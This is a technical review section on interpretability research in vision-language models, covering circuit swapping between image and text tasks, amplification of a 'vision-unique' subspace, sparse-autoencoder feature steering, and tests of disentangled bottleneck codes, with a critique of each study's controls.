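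### Exchanging components between visual and textual tasks

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B the same five tasks as images and as text. In the counting task, the model saw either a picture of several objects or a list of their names, and had to say how many were bananas. The other tasks were arithmetic, spatial order, factual recall and judging the mood of a scene.

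For each version of each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer. They estimated every component's importance, kept the most important ones unchanged, and replaced the others' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images.

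They divided each circuit by position and measured the overlap between its visual and textual versions, on a scale where 0% is the overlap expected from random circuits. The overlap was close to zero at the positions of the image or the list, 12% at the question, and 38% at the last position, where the answer appears.

Circuits that share few components can still perform the same function, so the researchers swapped parts between the visual and textual circuits. Each circuit worked almost as well with the other's components at the question positions or at the last position. At the image or list positions, swapping worked no better than using random components. The models therefore process the image and the list differently, but handle the question and produce the answer in similar ways.

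Nikankin and colleagues changed which components stayed active rather than what information they carried, so their exchange differs from swapping codes between two inputs. Their result shows that the early processing of images and text is separate, but it does not show that the resulting vectors hold separate content. A picture of three bananas and a list with three bananas could go through different components and still produce vectors that both encode the number three.

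In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues copied image vectors from later layers into earlier ones and ran the model again. Image vectors become more similar to those of the matching text in later layers, which may be too late for the question tokens to benefit. Accuracy on the visual tasks rose by an average of 4.6 points, closing about a third of the gap with text. One result, a gain of 17.8 points for Pixtral on judging mood, accounts for about a quarter of the total gain.

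The researchers picked the best pair of layers from many combinations, which would produce some gain by chance. As a control, they applied similar copying to the text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. But text accuracy was already higher, so it had less room to rise. Early layers never normally receive vectors from late ones, so the experiment also shows that an unnatural state need not be harmful.

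### Amplifying a "vision-unique" subspace

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPID*, amplified what they call vision-unique information in 22 models on 14 benchmarks. The name refers to partial information decomposition, but they defined the vision-unique part geometrically. At one layer, they found the 64 directions along which the text vectors varied most and removed these directions from the image vectors. The 32 directions along which the remainder varied most formed the vision-unique subspace. They then multiplied each image vector's component in this subspace by 1 + α and left the rest unchanged. They chose the layer and α, which ranged from 1 to 12, using 100 labelled questions for each model and benchmark.

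Average accuracy rose from 70.3% to 75.4%. To see which questions benefited, Kim, Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort them by the evidence they require. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points on questions that require looking at the image and by 3.5 points on questions that can be answered from the text alone. If the subspace held only visual content, the gap between these two gains should have been much larger. Accuracy rose by 9.6 points on questions that combine text and image, but more than half of those questions come from two benchmarks that compare generated pictures, so the type of question may not be the reason for the larger gain.

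Most of the improvement came from three models in the ViGoRL family. With a fixed rule for choosing the layer and α, their accuracy rose 22% to 45% in relative terms, while the other 19 models gained an average of 0.8%. ViGoRL models learn to reason about a picture before they answer, but the benchmarks compared the scores of the answer options directly, which may partly explain why their initial accuracy was low.

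The most informative control changed the picture. For the models that relied most on text, these were the gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

| What the question requires | Matching picture | Picture from another question | Blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | +22.6 | +17.7 | +1.3 |
| Text suggests the answer | +15.3 | +7.4 | 0.0 |
| Looking at the image | +13.1 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Text and image together | +13.9 | −3.3 | +0.3 |

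On questions that require the image, the gain disappeared when the models were given the wrong picture, so after the intervention they were using what the right picture showed. But questions that need no picture gained the most and kept most of that gain even with an unrelated picture, which extra visual content can't explain. A likelier reason is that these models had been repeating one answer option, which made up 72% of their answers before the intervention and 54% afterwards. Anything that reduced this repetition could also have let them use visual information they already had.

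On 15 combinations of model and benchmark, amplifying the vision-unique directions with α = 1 raised accuracy by 0.47 points, while amplifying 32 random directions as a control raised it by 0.07. The control is not an equal comparison, because amplifying random directions changes the vectors much less. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, 32 random directions contain on average only 0.8% of a vector's squared length, and the vision-unique directions contain far more by design. Amplifying the directions that image and text share is a better comparison because it also changed many answers, and it lowered accuracy by 1.67 points. The choice of direction therefore seems to matter, but this doesn't show that the chosen directions hold only visual content. Image and text can represent the same concept in different directions, so a direction that is rare in text vectors may still carry shared content.

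### Steering single features

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B and changed one feature at a time. They fixed the chosen feature at the same value for all image tokens and passed the reconstructed vectors to the language model. In one test, they gave the model a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised a "pencil" feature, the poem gradually became one about pencils. In another, as they lowered a "knife" feature below zero, the model first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out, while it still described the strawberries next to them.

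For a broader test, they asked the model to describe an image in one word while setting features to 100, one at a time. They then used CLIP to compare the word with the images that most strongly activated the feature. For the white image, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259 over 1,000 features. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase is about half the difference between them. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ten features, the similarity rose from 0.211 to 0.263.

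The language model clearly responds to these features. But making it mention pencils by forcing a feature to an extreme value doesn't prove that it relies on that feature when the image contains a pencil. The knife example comes closer to testing this, because it removes something that was already there. Neither example shows whether the content is image-only, since captions often mention pencils and knives.

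Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) began with the model's ordinary predictions in *From What to How*. They split CLIP's final image representation into sparse features and estimated how much the match score y would fall if a feature's activation a were set to zero:

y − y(a = 0) ≈ a · ∂y/∂a.

One backward pass gives this estimate for every feature, whereas removing features one by one takes a separate calculation for each. In a check of the estimates on 5,000 ImageNet images, removing features in order of estimated importance lowered the match score faster than removing them in random order. Only a normalisation and a linear map follow this point in CLIP's image encoder, so other components have little opportunity to compensate for the removed features.

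Dreyer and colleagues' most convincing example is a skin cancer classifier trained on embeddings from a medical version of CLIP. One of the most influential features responded to a red hue and counted as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as one would expect if the classifier treated red as a sign of a harmless lesion.

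They also retrained the classifier with random amounts of the red feature's direction added to the embeddings, so that the direction was no longer a useful clue. Adding red to the images then lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The red tint's effect therefore depended largely on that direction.

### Tests of a bottleneck's own codes

The main evidence for DisentangledSSL and IndiSeek comes from newly trained classifiers and simulations. For DisentangledSSL, a classifier trained on the specific codes alone detected sarcasm better than a separate classifier trained on the combined codes. This shows how useful each set of codes is for detecting sarcasm, but not which codes a finished model would use if it had both.

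The bottlenecks in models that write answers also fall short of the worked test's standard, at least in their main published experiments. VIB-Probe changes a model's behaviour by shrinking attention heads, not by altering its own code. IF-Prune removes whole image tokens, which can contain both shared and image-only content. In Vittle, half of the original vector bypasses the bottleneck, so the model might answer correctly even without the code. It is still unclear whether any other bottleneck method has passed such a test on its own codes.

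This test could be run on a small scale without a large model. Clevr-4, the synthetic image set Vo and colleagues used for their probes, has captions that can mention texture and omit shape. One could train a classifier to predict both properties from the shared and image-only codes, then freeze it and swap the image-only codes of two pictures. If the codes are separate and the classifier uses them as labelled, its shape prediction should match the swapped-in code and its texture prediction should stay the same. If some shape information has leaked into the shared code, as it did even with FAnchor, the classifier would receive conflicting evidence after a swap, and its predictions would show which code it relied on.
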